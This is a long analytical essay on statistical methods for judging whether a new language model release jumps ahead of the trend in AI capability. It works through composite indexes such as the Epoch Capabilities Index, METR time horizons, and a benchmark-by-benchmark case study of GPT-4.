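Judgement without fixed weights also leaves room for disagreement. According to an older NBER chapter on business cycles, the definition sets no number of activities that must expand or contract, and no diffusion index had proved clearly better than all the others. The NBER committee has more authority than any evaluator of language models, and its members don't sell what they are judging. A developer that judged its own results without fixed weights would be much less convincing, so it would do better to state a numerical rule in advance.

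### Three metrics out of four

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up, using several metrics: its Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The study concerns the pace of progress over several years instead of a jump by one release, but it raises the same question of what to conclude when only some metrics show a change.

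Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, from a straight line to a hyperbola. One of the eight was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, predicted the next six months of scores, and measured the error. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is fairer than checking how well each curve fits all the data, because a more flexible curve can fit known scores closely and still predict new ones badly.

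On three of the four metrics, two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch AI checked whether the result depended on how it prepared the data:

- It used only models that set a new record, then only the main numbered releases of three large developers.
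- It gave every day the value of the best model available so far, so that a burst of releases would not carry extra weight.
- It also drew straight lines between records, because frequent small releases can otherwise look like faster progress.
- It dropped single data points, or a tenth of the days at a time, and noted which curves then came out ahead of the winner.

The main conclusions held in all four versions of the data. Several other curves that steepen over time predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the evidence for a speedup is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Epoch AI describes the last check as approximate, not a formal test.

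Three of the four metrics sped up, but all three are in programming and mathematics, so they provide less evidence than three independent metrics would. At a correlation of 0.6, three metrics carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and these three may be more strongly correlated than that. Epoch AI itself warns that the speedup may not be general. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, and computers can check the answers automatically, which makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on tasks without easy checks may not have accelerated.

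WeirdML also involves programming, so subject matter alone can't explain why it differs. Epoch AI suggests that the test conditions are the reason, since models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on working under such limits. But WeirdML has only about one year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect, so its result is weak evidence that progress on this kind of task stayed steady.

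The *k*-of-*m* test would assess the claim that at least three of the four metrics sped up. The multiplier is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the third-smallest p-value would have to be below 2.5% to pass at the 5% level. We can't apply the test to Epoch AI's published results because Epoch AI compared prediction errors and did not calculate p-values. Passing would show only that the three speedups were unlikely to be noise. Testing whether progress sped up more widely would require repeating the analysis with metrics from other fields, and Epoch AI says that few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models to allow this.

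## Combining benchmarks into one index

Reporting every metric separately gives the reader twenty values but no overall answer about whether the release broke the trend. Combining the benchmarks first gives each release one score, one list of earlier records and one years-of-progress value. The analyst then runs a single test, with a 5% chance of a false jump, instead of twenty independent tests with a 64% chance of at least one. However, two indexes built from the same scores can disagree about the size of a jump if they combine the scores differently.

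### Weighted averages

The simplest index multiplies each benchmark score by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, builds its Intelligence Index this way. A weighted average is easy to check by hand. For example, a 20-point gain on a benchmark with a 10% weight raises the index by two points.

A weighted average needs a score for every model on every benchmark. If a developer skips the hardest test, leaving it out raises the model's average. Benchmarks also saturate one by one, so the publisher has to replace them and issue a new version of the index. Suppose an index gives four benchmarks equal weight. Model A scores 95, 90, 80 and 55, for an index of 80, and a newer model B scores 97, 92, 84 and 65, for 84.5. The publisher then swaps the first benchmark for a harder one, on which A scores 15 and B scores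 35. In the new version A scores 60 and B scores 69, so B's lead doubles from 4.5 points to 9.

B's lead over A has doubled from 4.5 points to 9, although neither model has changed. Someone who compares B's new score of 69 with A's old score of 80 would conclude that B is worse. To calculate years of progress after such a change, the publisher has to run enough old models on the new benchmark to establish a new yearly rate.

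### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time, on one scale. Ho and colleagues applied the idea to whole benchmarks with this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

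- **C** is the model's capability. Epoch AI publishes its estimate of C as the model's ECI.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The equation predicts a score of 50% for a model whose capability equals the difficulty.
- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty.
- **σ** is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

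Put differently, the log-odds of the score equal α × (C − D), so they rise in a straight line with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
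| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. These gains are equal on the index, but someone looking only at the percentages would see a jump on ARC-AGI.

The equation also allows comparisons between models that have no benchmark in common. For example, suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 130. A second model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A score of 88% has log-odds of 2, so this model's capability is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, or 150. Since it scored 50% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must also be 150. A new model took only the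 hard benchmark and scored 73%, which has log-odds of 1. Its capability is therefore 160, 30 points above the old model's.

This comparison depends on the model that took both tests. If its developer had trained it heavily on tasks like those in the hard benchmark, it might have scored 62% there. The hard benchmark's estimated difficulty would then be about 145, and the new model's estimated capability would be 155 instead of 160. An actual index links benchmarks through many models, so the errors partly cancel.

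Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. This left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then used a standard least-squares program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the common-sense test WinoGrande a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. Zero is arbitrary on this scale, as it is in Celsius,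 so we can compare differences between models but can't say that a model at 150 is 15% more capable than one at 130.

The equation explained about 86% of the variation in scores. For individual benchmarks, it explained an average of 71% among those with more than 25 scores and 81% among those with more than 40. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

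Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The median was 62% among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison. This is decent evidence that the index captures something beyond the tests that go into it, although many of those tests involve coding, as METR's tasks do.

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best value. The published ECI is the mean of that range, with a 90% interval around it. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It does not use release dates, so a steady trend is not built into the scores.

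### From index points to years

According to Epoch AI, the record index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. We can apply the same formula to the index as to any other metric. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.71 in April 2026, 49 days after GPT-5.4 Pro set one of 158.55. The gain of 3.16 points equals 2.7 months of progress at 14 points a year. Since 1.6 months had passed, GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.1 months ahead of the trend.

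None of the twelve records from o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was more than about two months early by this calculation, and five came one to two months late. The rate comes from a line through these same records, so progress looks a little smoother than it would have at the time. The measurement error is also larger than most of the jumps. GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval runs from 159.0 to 164.9, which is about five months of progress.

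The first reasoning models made a much larger jump. In September 2024 o1-mini reached 136.64, when the record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00, set 84 days before. The size of that jump in months depends on what we take to be the earlier rate:

| Earlier rate | Points a year | Months early |
|---|---|---|
| All of Epoch AI's data up to April 2024 | 8 | 7 |
| Models without reasoning, to early 2025 | 6 | 10.5 |
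| The records of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 24 |

I trust the two-year figure least. GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130, so before Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record may have risen by anywhere from zero to seven points a year. The rate of 8 points relies partly on models from before 2023, and Epoch AI cautions that those models' scores are highly uncertain. Combining benchmarks removes the choice of metric, but the choice of baseline can still more than triple the result.

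### Testing for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues also asked how soon an index would show that progress had sped up. Nobody knows the true capability of real models, so they ran the test on simulated ones:

1. They drew a line for model capability that rose at the actual rate of 0.55 units a year on their scale, and then at a multiple of that rate from a chosen date, such as the start of 2027. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate.
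2. They scattered models around the line with random noise. In their example there were 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model received scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores too close to 0% or 100% were left out.
3. They estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, using the same equation as for real models.
4. They fitted two joined straight lines to the best models, with the program choosing the date of the bend. If the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio, they counted an acceleration.

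With moderate noise, this procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. At 600 models in ten years, about 10 to 15 new models appear in that time, so the result is little help in judging a single release. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

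The drawback is that in simulations without any acceleration, the procedure reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose one in ten periods we examine contains a real acceleration. Even if the procedure never missed one, only 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38), or 23%, of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag periods for further investigation. An index leaves only one metric to test, but the false alarm rate won't fall to 5% unless somebody sets the threshold to achieve that. The threshold has to be high because the procedure also searches for the date of the bend.

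In the real data, the procedure put the bend in April 2024. The rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of Ho and colleagues' threshold of two. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7. Given the false alarms, neither figure would be convincing without the other evidence of a change in 2024.

### What an index can hide

Combining benchmarks dilutes a jump on any one of them. Suppose a model is tested on ten benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. It scores 50% on nine of them and 98% on the tenth, a hacking test. The hacking score alone implies a capability of 190, almost three years of progress above 150. A plain least-squares fit to all ten scores gives the capability that predicts their average of 54.8%, which is 151.9, or seven weeks of progress above 150.

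The average of ten separate capability estimates would have risen by four points, twice as much as the fitted index. The index rises less because it is fitted to percentage scores, and near the top of the S-curve a large gain in capability adds little to the score. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their own field. A flat index is therefore poor evidence against a jump in one dangerous skill.

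The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 100 random selections from the benchmarks, and the yearly rate was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of them. A gain of one unit could therefore equal 1.6 to 2.3 years of progress. They also found that capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI developers had reported than on those they had not, a difference of two to three months of progress. However, random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences almost as large.

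The fit sets the weights in such an index, but they still depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Each benchmark enters as one score, whether it has a hundred questions or 16,000, so splitting one into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice, even with the same answers. Fitting the equation to individual questions avoids this, as Epoch AI did for the mathematics index in its test of whether progress had sped up. For many benchmarks, however, only the overall score is available.

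A model's score can also change without new tests of that model, because each update fits all models and benchmarks again. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 when the data start in 2023 and 2.61 when they include earlier years. The yearly rate changes more, from 0.55 to 0.42. Epoch AI told a reader that it roughly planned to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as it added benchmarks. The other models' scores could still change. An analyst should take the new score, the old record and the rate from the same edition of the index, and keep a copy of the edition from before the release to see how much of a jump came from the recalculation.

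The index may also misplace a model that is far ahead of all the others. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. An exceptionally strong model might have few scores in that range because it would score above 90% on most older tests. Its place on the scale would then depend on a handful of new, hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect the fit overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because almost every model so far has scored near zero on them. If a new model scores 50% on one, it may be far more capable than its predecessors, or the benchmark may be easier than estimated. Results from other models will help distinguish these explanations, but only after the release.

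### Does a point always mean the same?

Dividing an index gain by a yearly rate assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says this should hold in theory for its index, the ECI, where a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, and that the ECI's steps come from its modelling assumptions.

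One assumption is that scores rise with capability along an S-curve. On a benchmark with a slope of one, a score of 27% means a capability one unit below the difficulty, and 88% means two units above it, so going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did, and on that line the larger step is only 2.7 times the smaller one. Lewis considers this a minor problem, because the broad pattern would look much the same with any reasonable curve.

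He is more worried that the benchmarks are changing. Since 2024 researchers have written many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. An index that adds these tests gives more weight to those strengths, so steady progress can look like an acceleration. The equation can separate the effect of better models from the effect of changed benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't measure the distances between them.

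As evidence, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. He suspects that the time horizon has a similar flaw. METR's task collection combines short, simple software actions with longer tasks, and the trend bends at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. If he is right, the fact that both the ECI and the time horizon show an acceleration in 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if capabilities had really accelerated while benchmarks became sharper.

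Using benchmarks with identical slopes would partly fix the ECI scale. One ECI point now raises the log-odds of the expected score by 0.08 on WeirdML and by 0.21 on ARC-AGI. With equal slopes, which the Rasch model in educational testing requires, a point would raise the log-odds equally on every benchmark. Lewis replies that this would measure exactly how well models answer benchmark questions, which need not be proportional to how well they do the work the questions represent.

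The best defence of the years-of-progress value is that it measures time, so it doesn't need a scale with equal steps of capability. If we stretch or squeeze the vertical axis on a chart of records against dates, the records and the trend curve move together, and the curve still reaches any given record on the same date. The choice of scale only matters when we extend the trend beyond the last record, because we then have to choose the units in which it continues as a straight line.

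Suppose the record ECI score rose steadily from 146 to 160 over the past year, and a new model reaches 163 tomorrow. At 14 points a year, the model is 2.6 months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI reported that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when it launched the ECI. At that rate, if the horizon was one hour a year ago, it is now about seven hours, and the new model reaches 10.6. A linear trend in hours rises by six hours a year, which puts the model about seven months ahead.

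In this example, the past records support 2.6 months. The index rose steadily, so the number of hours grew faster and faster, and a straight line fitted to the hours would have repeatedly predicted too few. Past records can rule out some scales, but several usually remain. These scales disagree more as the jump gets larger, and they disagree most when we compare jumps that happened years apart at different levels of the scale. For a lead of two or three months over a recent, regular trend, the choice of scale makes little difference.

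Those who distrust the scale altogether can measure how long other developers take to pass a record, which uses only the order of the scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 after 104 days, and Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 after 103. These figures also depend on how hard competitors were trying, and they are not available on release day.

### Several abilities and single fields

A model that improves at coding but not at vision has no natural place on a single scale. Ho and colleagues suggest extending their framework to several abilities. With two, C₁ and C₂, the equation could become

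score = σ(a₁ × C₁ + a₂ × C₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ state how much a benchmark depends on each ability and d sets its overall difficulty. A jump in hacking could then raise C₂ by a large amount and leave C₁ where it was.

There are too few scores to estimate many separate abilities. Fitting one ability to the 179 models and 38 benchmarks requires 253 independent parameters, or about five scores per parameter. Two abilities would need 466 parameters, and four would need 886, or 1.5 scores per parameter. The abilities are also ambiguous, because we can replace two of them with suitable mixtures of the two without changing any predicted score. To call one ability "coding", the analyst has to add an assumption, for instance that certain benchmarks depend on nothing else. A different assumption could attribute part of the same jump to the other ability.

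Epoch AI's *Overview* lists versions of the ECI for software engineering and mathematics, and there is a separate one for cybersecurity. All are on the same scale as the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. At 14 points a year, that 5-point gap equals about four months of progress. A single-field index dilutes a jump in its field less than the general index does, but it rests on less data. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a field, and with two, one faulty benchmark can produce most of a jump.

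METR's time horizon is also close to an index for one field. Lewis points out that METR fits nearly the same S-curve, but defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time people need for it. METR measures that time directly instead of estimating difficulty from the models' scores. The result is in hours, which are easier to interpret than points.

Choosing among indexes brings back the multiple-comparisons problem on a smaller scale. An analyst who checks the general index, the three field indexes and the time horizon runs five tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false jump, the chance of at least one is 23% when the tests are independent. In practice it is somewhat lower because the indexes overlap. For example, the general and mathematics indexes share benchmarks. Checking developers' own indexes as well, such as Anthropic's, adds further chances of a false jump.

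The risk is much greater if the analyst can choose the benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's overview, the general index includes 41 benchmarks, which allow about two trillion subsets. When it launched the index, Epoch AI planned to let users choose their own benchmarks. That is useful for someone who cares about a particular kind of work and chooses before seeing the results, but someone who chooses afterwards can probably find a subset on which almost any new model shows a jump.

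A sensible rule is to name the general index as the main test before the release and to add a field index only where there is a specific concern. Two tests at 2.5% each keep the overall chance of a false jump at or below 5%. There are still too few records for a walk-forward test to reach such a threshold. Epoch AI's list contains 18 successive records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, and 16 of them have the two earlier records that a trend requires. The next record's p-value therefore could not have been lower than 1/17, or about 6%, however large its jump.

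## GPT-4 under each rule

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it is the first model in Epoch AI's list of record index scores. Many people at the time called it a leap, and enough scores from before and after it are public to check that claim. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) compares it on seven benchmarks with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, and with other developers' best results. Nobody appears to have converted those scores into years of progress, so the values below are new calculations from published scores and dates.

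### Seven benchmarks and their earlier records

Besides MMLU and WinoGrande, the seven include HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible ending for an everyday scene, and ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. HumanEval contains short programming problems, DROP tests reading comprehension with some arithmetic, and GSM8K consists of school math word problems.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best outside model, prompted only | Best outside result of any kind |
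|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 75.2 (October 2022) |
| HellaSwag | 95.3 | 85.5 | 84.2 | 85.6 (April 2020) |
| ARC | 96.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 86.5 (February 2022) |
| WinoGrande | 87.5 | 81.6 | 85.1 | 85.1 (April 2022) |
| HumanEval | 67.0 | 48.1 | 26.2 | 65.8 (July 2022) |
| DROP | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 88.4 (September 2020) |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 (November 2022) |

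"Prompted only" means that the model saw at most a few worked examples in its prompt. The last column also includes systems trained for the benchmark or combined with extra components. GPT-4's median margin is 16.4 points over GPT-3.5, 11.1 over the best prompted-only model and 4.7 over the best result of any kind. Years-of-progress values use the best result of any kind as the record.

### Three usable trends

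Three of the seven benchmarks have at least two earlier records with known dates. MMLU is the simplest case:

1. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark in September 2020, gives a best score of 48.9%, from a question-answering system called UnifiedQA.
2. The last record before GPT-4 was 75.2%, which a version of Google's PaLM model reached in October 2022. The record had risen 26.3 points in 25 months, or 1.05 points a month.
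3. GPT-4 added 11.2 points, which equals 10.6 months of progress at that rate.
4. Five months had passed since October, so GPT-4 was 5.6 months early.

When the same scores are measured in log-odds, GPT-4 arrived 11 months ahead of the trend. The straight line between the two records fits the period fairly well. It predicts 71% for June 2022, when the actual record was about 68%.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier GSM8K results as error rates. The lowest error rate fell from 45% in October 2021 to 25.6%, then 16.8%, and then 12.7% in November 2022, which was the paper's own result. The HumanEval series starts in July 2021 with OpenAI's programming model Codex, which solved 28.8% of the problems.

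| | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 48.9% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| Last record before GPT-4 | 75.2% | 87.3% | 65.8% |
| Earlier rate (points a month) | 1.05 | 2.48 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4's gain (points) | 11.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Gain in months of progress | 10.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Months since the last record | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Months early, in percentage points | 5.6 | −2.1 | −7.6 |
| Months early, in log-odds | 11.0 | −0.1 | −7.6 |

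The GSM8K value depends on the period used to measure the rate of progress. Progress had slowed by the second half of 2022, and at the rate from June to November, GPT-4 was 1.7 months early measured in points and 3.8 months early in log-odds. OpenAI had also mixed part of the benchmark's training problems into GPT-4's training data, which may have raised its score. On the other hand, Uesato and colleagues' system wrote 96 solutions to every problem and used a second model to choose among them, while GPT-4 wrote one.

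HumanEval has the same imbalance. Its 65.8% came from CodeT, which has a model write many programs and tests for them, then keeps a program that does well on the tests. The underlying model was itself one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. GPT-4's margin of 1.2 points is two of the 164 problems, well within chance. The finding that GPT-4 was about seven months late hardly depends on the Codex score, because a first record of 50% would still give −7.1 months.

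MATH has a record series too, but GPT-4 set no record there on its release. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Google's mathematics model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022, and that a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics reached 69.6% the following May. The benchmark appeared in March 2021, so the record had risen 2.7 points a month up to Minerva, and at that rate the new record came about three months late. That rate comes entirely from Minerva's jump. Steinhardt also guessed that about eight points of the later gain came from training the model to write out solutions step by step, a technique that did not depend on GPT-4.

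On DROP, GPT-4 scored below a record from 2020. For the other three benchmarks, OpenAI's table gives only the latest record, but we can still calculate how slow earlier progress would have to be for GPT-4 to count as early. GPT-4 beat HellaSwag's 35-month-old record by 9.7 points, so it was early only if the record had been rising by less than 3.3 points a year. The corresponding limits are 9.0 points a year for ARC and 2.6 for WinoGrande. OpenAI compiled this list of records, and any higher score it overlooked would make GPT-4 less early.

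### GPT-3.5 as the baseline

A comparison with the developer's previous model usually makes a jump look larger, and with GPT-3.5 the date matters as much as the score. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch announcement, explains that the company had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a test run of its new training system. Most people first met a GPT-3.5 model in ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. These are GPT-4's values in percentage points, with the same monthly rates as before:

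| Baseline | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field's record | 5.6 months early | 2.1 late | 7.6 late |
| GPT-3.5, dated March 2022 | 3.6 early | 2.0 early | 5.9 late |
| GPT-3.5, dated November 2022 | 11.6 early | 10.0 early | 2.1 early |

Only the last row looks like a general leap. It reflects what ChatGPT users experienced, because two models developed about a year apart reached the public within four months. It is weak evidence of the pace of research.

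GPT-4 could also be dated by when its training ended instead of when it was released. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, a LessWrong post, cites an OpenAI video as its source that training ended in August 2022. OpenAI then spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour, which it says did not improve exam performance. One commenter on Steinhardt's post had stayed out of the MMLU forecasts because they knew the result many months before the public did. If we date the score to August 2022, GPT-4 is more than a year ahead of the MMLU line instead of 5.6 months. But other developers also hold models back, so a fair trend would need their internal dates too. Those are rarely public, so release dates are the only ones we can apply to everyone.

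### One metric, the median and the share

By AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, GPT-4 was not discontinuous on any benchmark with a usable trend. A discontinuity was impossible in percentage points, because even a perfect MMLU score would have been only about 19 months ahead of trend. With a threshold of six months, the result depends on the scale. GPT-4's MMLU score was 5.6 months early in percentage points, just under the threshold, and 11 months early in log-odds, well over it.

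The risk of finding a jump only by searching many benchmarks is smaller than usual for MMLU. Steinhardt commissioned public forecasts on MMLU and MATH in 2021, so MMLU was a metric of interest well before anyone knew how GPT-4 would do on it. It also has about 14,000 questions, which makes its score less subject to chance. If the one-metric rule is to count GPT-4 as a jump, MMLU is the most defensible metric to use.

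The median of the three values is −2.1 months in percentage points and −0.1 months in log-odds, so the typical benchmark was on trend or slightly behind. None of the three is above six months in percentage points, and one is in log-odds. Of the other four benchmarks, DROP cannot be above six months, but HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande might be, if their records had been rising by less than 2.8, 6.2 and 1.7 points a year respectively. Between zero and three of the seven benchmarks are therefore above six months in percentage points, and the evidence cannot narrow this range. A walk-forward test doesn't help either, because GSM8K had four records before GPT-4 and only two of those had two earlier records themselves, so the lowest possible p-value is one in three.

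The exams that OpenAI emphasised are even less useful for judging whether GPT-4 broke the trend. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in around the bottom 10%. The difference is large, but without a score from an earlier model, there is no previous rate of improvement to compare it with. The exam results were also uneven. On the AMC 10, an American school mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, six points below GPT-3.5.

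### Why the index gives no verdict

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite that should settle disagreements between benchmarks, hardly reaches back before GPT-4. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had sped up, it added a GPT-3.5 score from an earlier analysis to extend the series back to March 2022. This gives only one earlier point, which isn't enough to calculate the rate of progress before GPT-4.

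Using a rate estimated from later data to test whether GPT-4 jumped is circular. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a speedup to April 2024, and GPT-4 is one of the few models that determine the slope of the slower period before it. A jump by GPT-4 would therefore change the rate used to measure that jump.

Progress after GPT-4's release was slow, as we would expect if the model had arrived early. The record rose only about four points in the 15 months until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the six points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning, it would have risen seven or eight. This is weak evidence, though, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score is wider than the whole gain in question.

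The three values in the table average 1.4 months late in percentage points and 1.1 months early in log-odds. This average is a rough composite, but with only three benchmarks it mostly reflects which three have old records.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the only metric here that covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 without a change of test. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's 50% time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's, and that both gains fit the long-term trend. At seven months per doubling, a factor of 36 is 5.2 doublings, or about 36 months of progress, and GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. A factor of 25 is 32.5 months of progress, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore about two months ahead of a trend line through GPT-3, and GPT-5 gained another three or four months.

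Most of GPT-4's jump in time horizon was a return to trend, because GPT-3.5 had fallen behind. METR's original estimates were 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and a little over five minutes for GPT-4. The horizon doubled only twice in the 22 months from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, which left GPT-3.5 eight months behind. It then grew ninefold in the next year, which is 22 months of progress at the trend rate. GPT-4 was therefore ten months ahead of the trend projected from GPT-3.5, but close to the longer trend line.

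The better description depends on whether GPT-3.5 really lagged. Horizon estimates of a few seconds rest mostly on very simple software actions, and luck on a few tasks could explain much of the difference. I put more weight on the longer comparison because an error in GPT-3.5's estimate doesn't affect it.

### GPT-4's leap compared with GPT-5's

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some commentators thought it was a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been. In response, Epoch AI compared the percentage-point gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements both times. It looked for widely cited benchmarks from each period, "in particular, those which the earlier version struggled at."

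The jumps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had to be measured on different tests. GPT-4 raised the MMLU score from GPT-3's 43.9% to 86.4%, a gain of 42.5 points, which left GPT-5 room to add at most 13.6. Before GPT-5 appeared, other OpenAI models were already close to the maximum score on the old benchmarks, with o3 at 93% on MMLU and o4-mini at 99% on HumanEval.

Almost any substantially better model will show a large gain on tests chosen this way. Using the same criterion for both leaps makes the comparison between them fairer, but it does not show whether either was larger than the trend predicted. The comparison also ignores the time between versions and the models OpenAI released in between. A GPT-5 that only matched o3 would have shown nearly the same gain over GPT-4.

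Epoch AI concedes that its approach is naive and that comparing progress across several benchmarks is difficult and subjective without a far more thorough statistical analysis. It also calls raw percentage points an imperfect measure near the top of the scale. It had no score for the original GPT-4 on three of the newer benchmarks, so it used a later version, in one case from April 2024. Later versions were probably better, so the gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 should be at least as large as the chart suggests.

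### What forecasters expected

Forecasts made before the release give a second baseline that doesn't depend on fitting a trend to past records. In July 2022, Steinhardt published probability distributions for the best MMLU and MATH scores at the end of June 2023. GPT-4's MMLU score fell at his 66th percentile, so he had given about a one-in-three chance to a higher score. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made similar forecasts but expected slightly more progress.

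Forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, did much worse, and GPT-4's MMLU score fell far outside the range they thought likely. But their median forecast in July was 72.5%, which Google had already passed in October with 75.2%. Hypermind's forecasters had also been far too low the year before, when they expected 57% for June 2022 and the record reached 68%. Much of their surprise at GPT-4 therefore came from underestimating the existing trend.

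The LessWrong retrospective evaluates its author's forecast, made a month before the release, that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU. The forecast used scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. It was close to the 80.5% that a straight line through the earlier records gives for March 2023. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, six or seven points above both. The author called the forecast fairly accurate because it was only 8.1% off in relative terms. A commenter objected that it implied an error rate of about 20%, roughly one and a half times GPT-4's 13.6%. Part of the miss came from underestimating the training run, which by a later estimate used about four times as much computing power as the author had assumed.

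OpenAI's own forecasts were better. The company had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of HumanEval by extrapolating from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. A model can be predictable in this way and still arrive early if its developer used more computing power than the calendar trend would suggest. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

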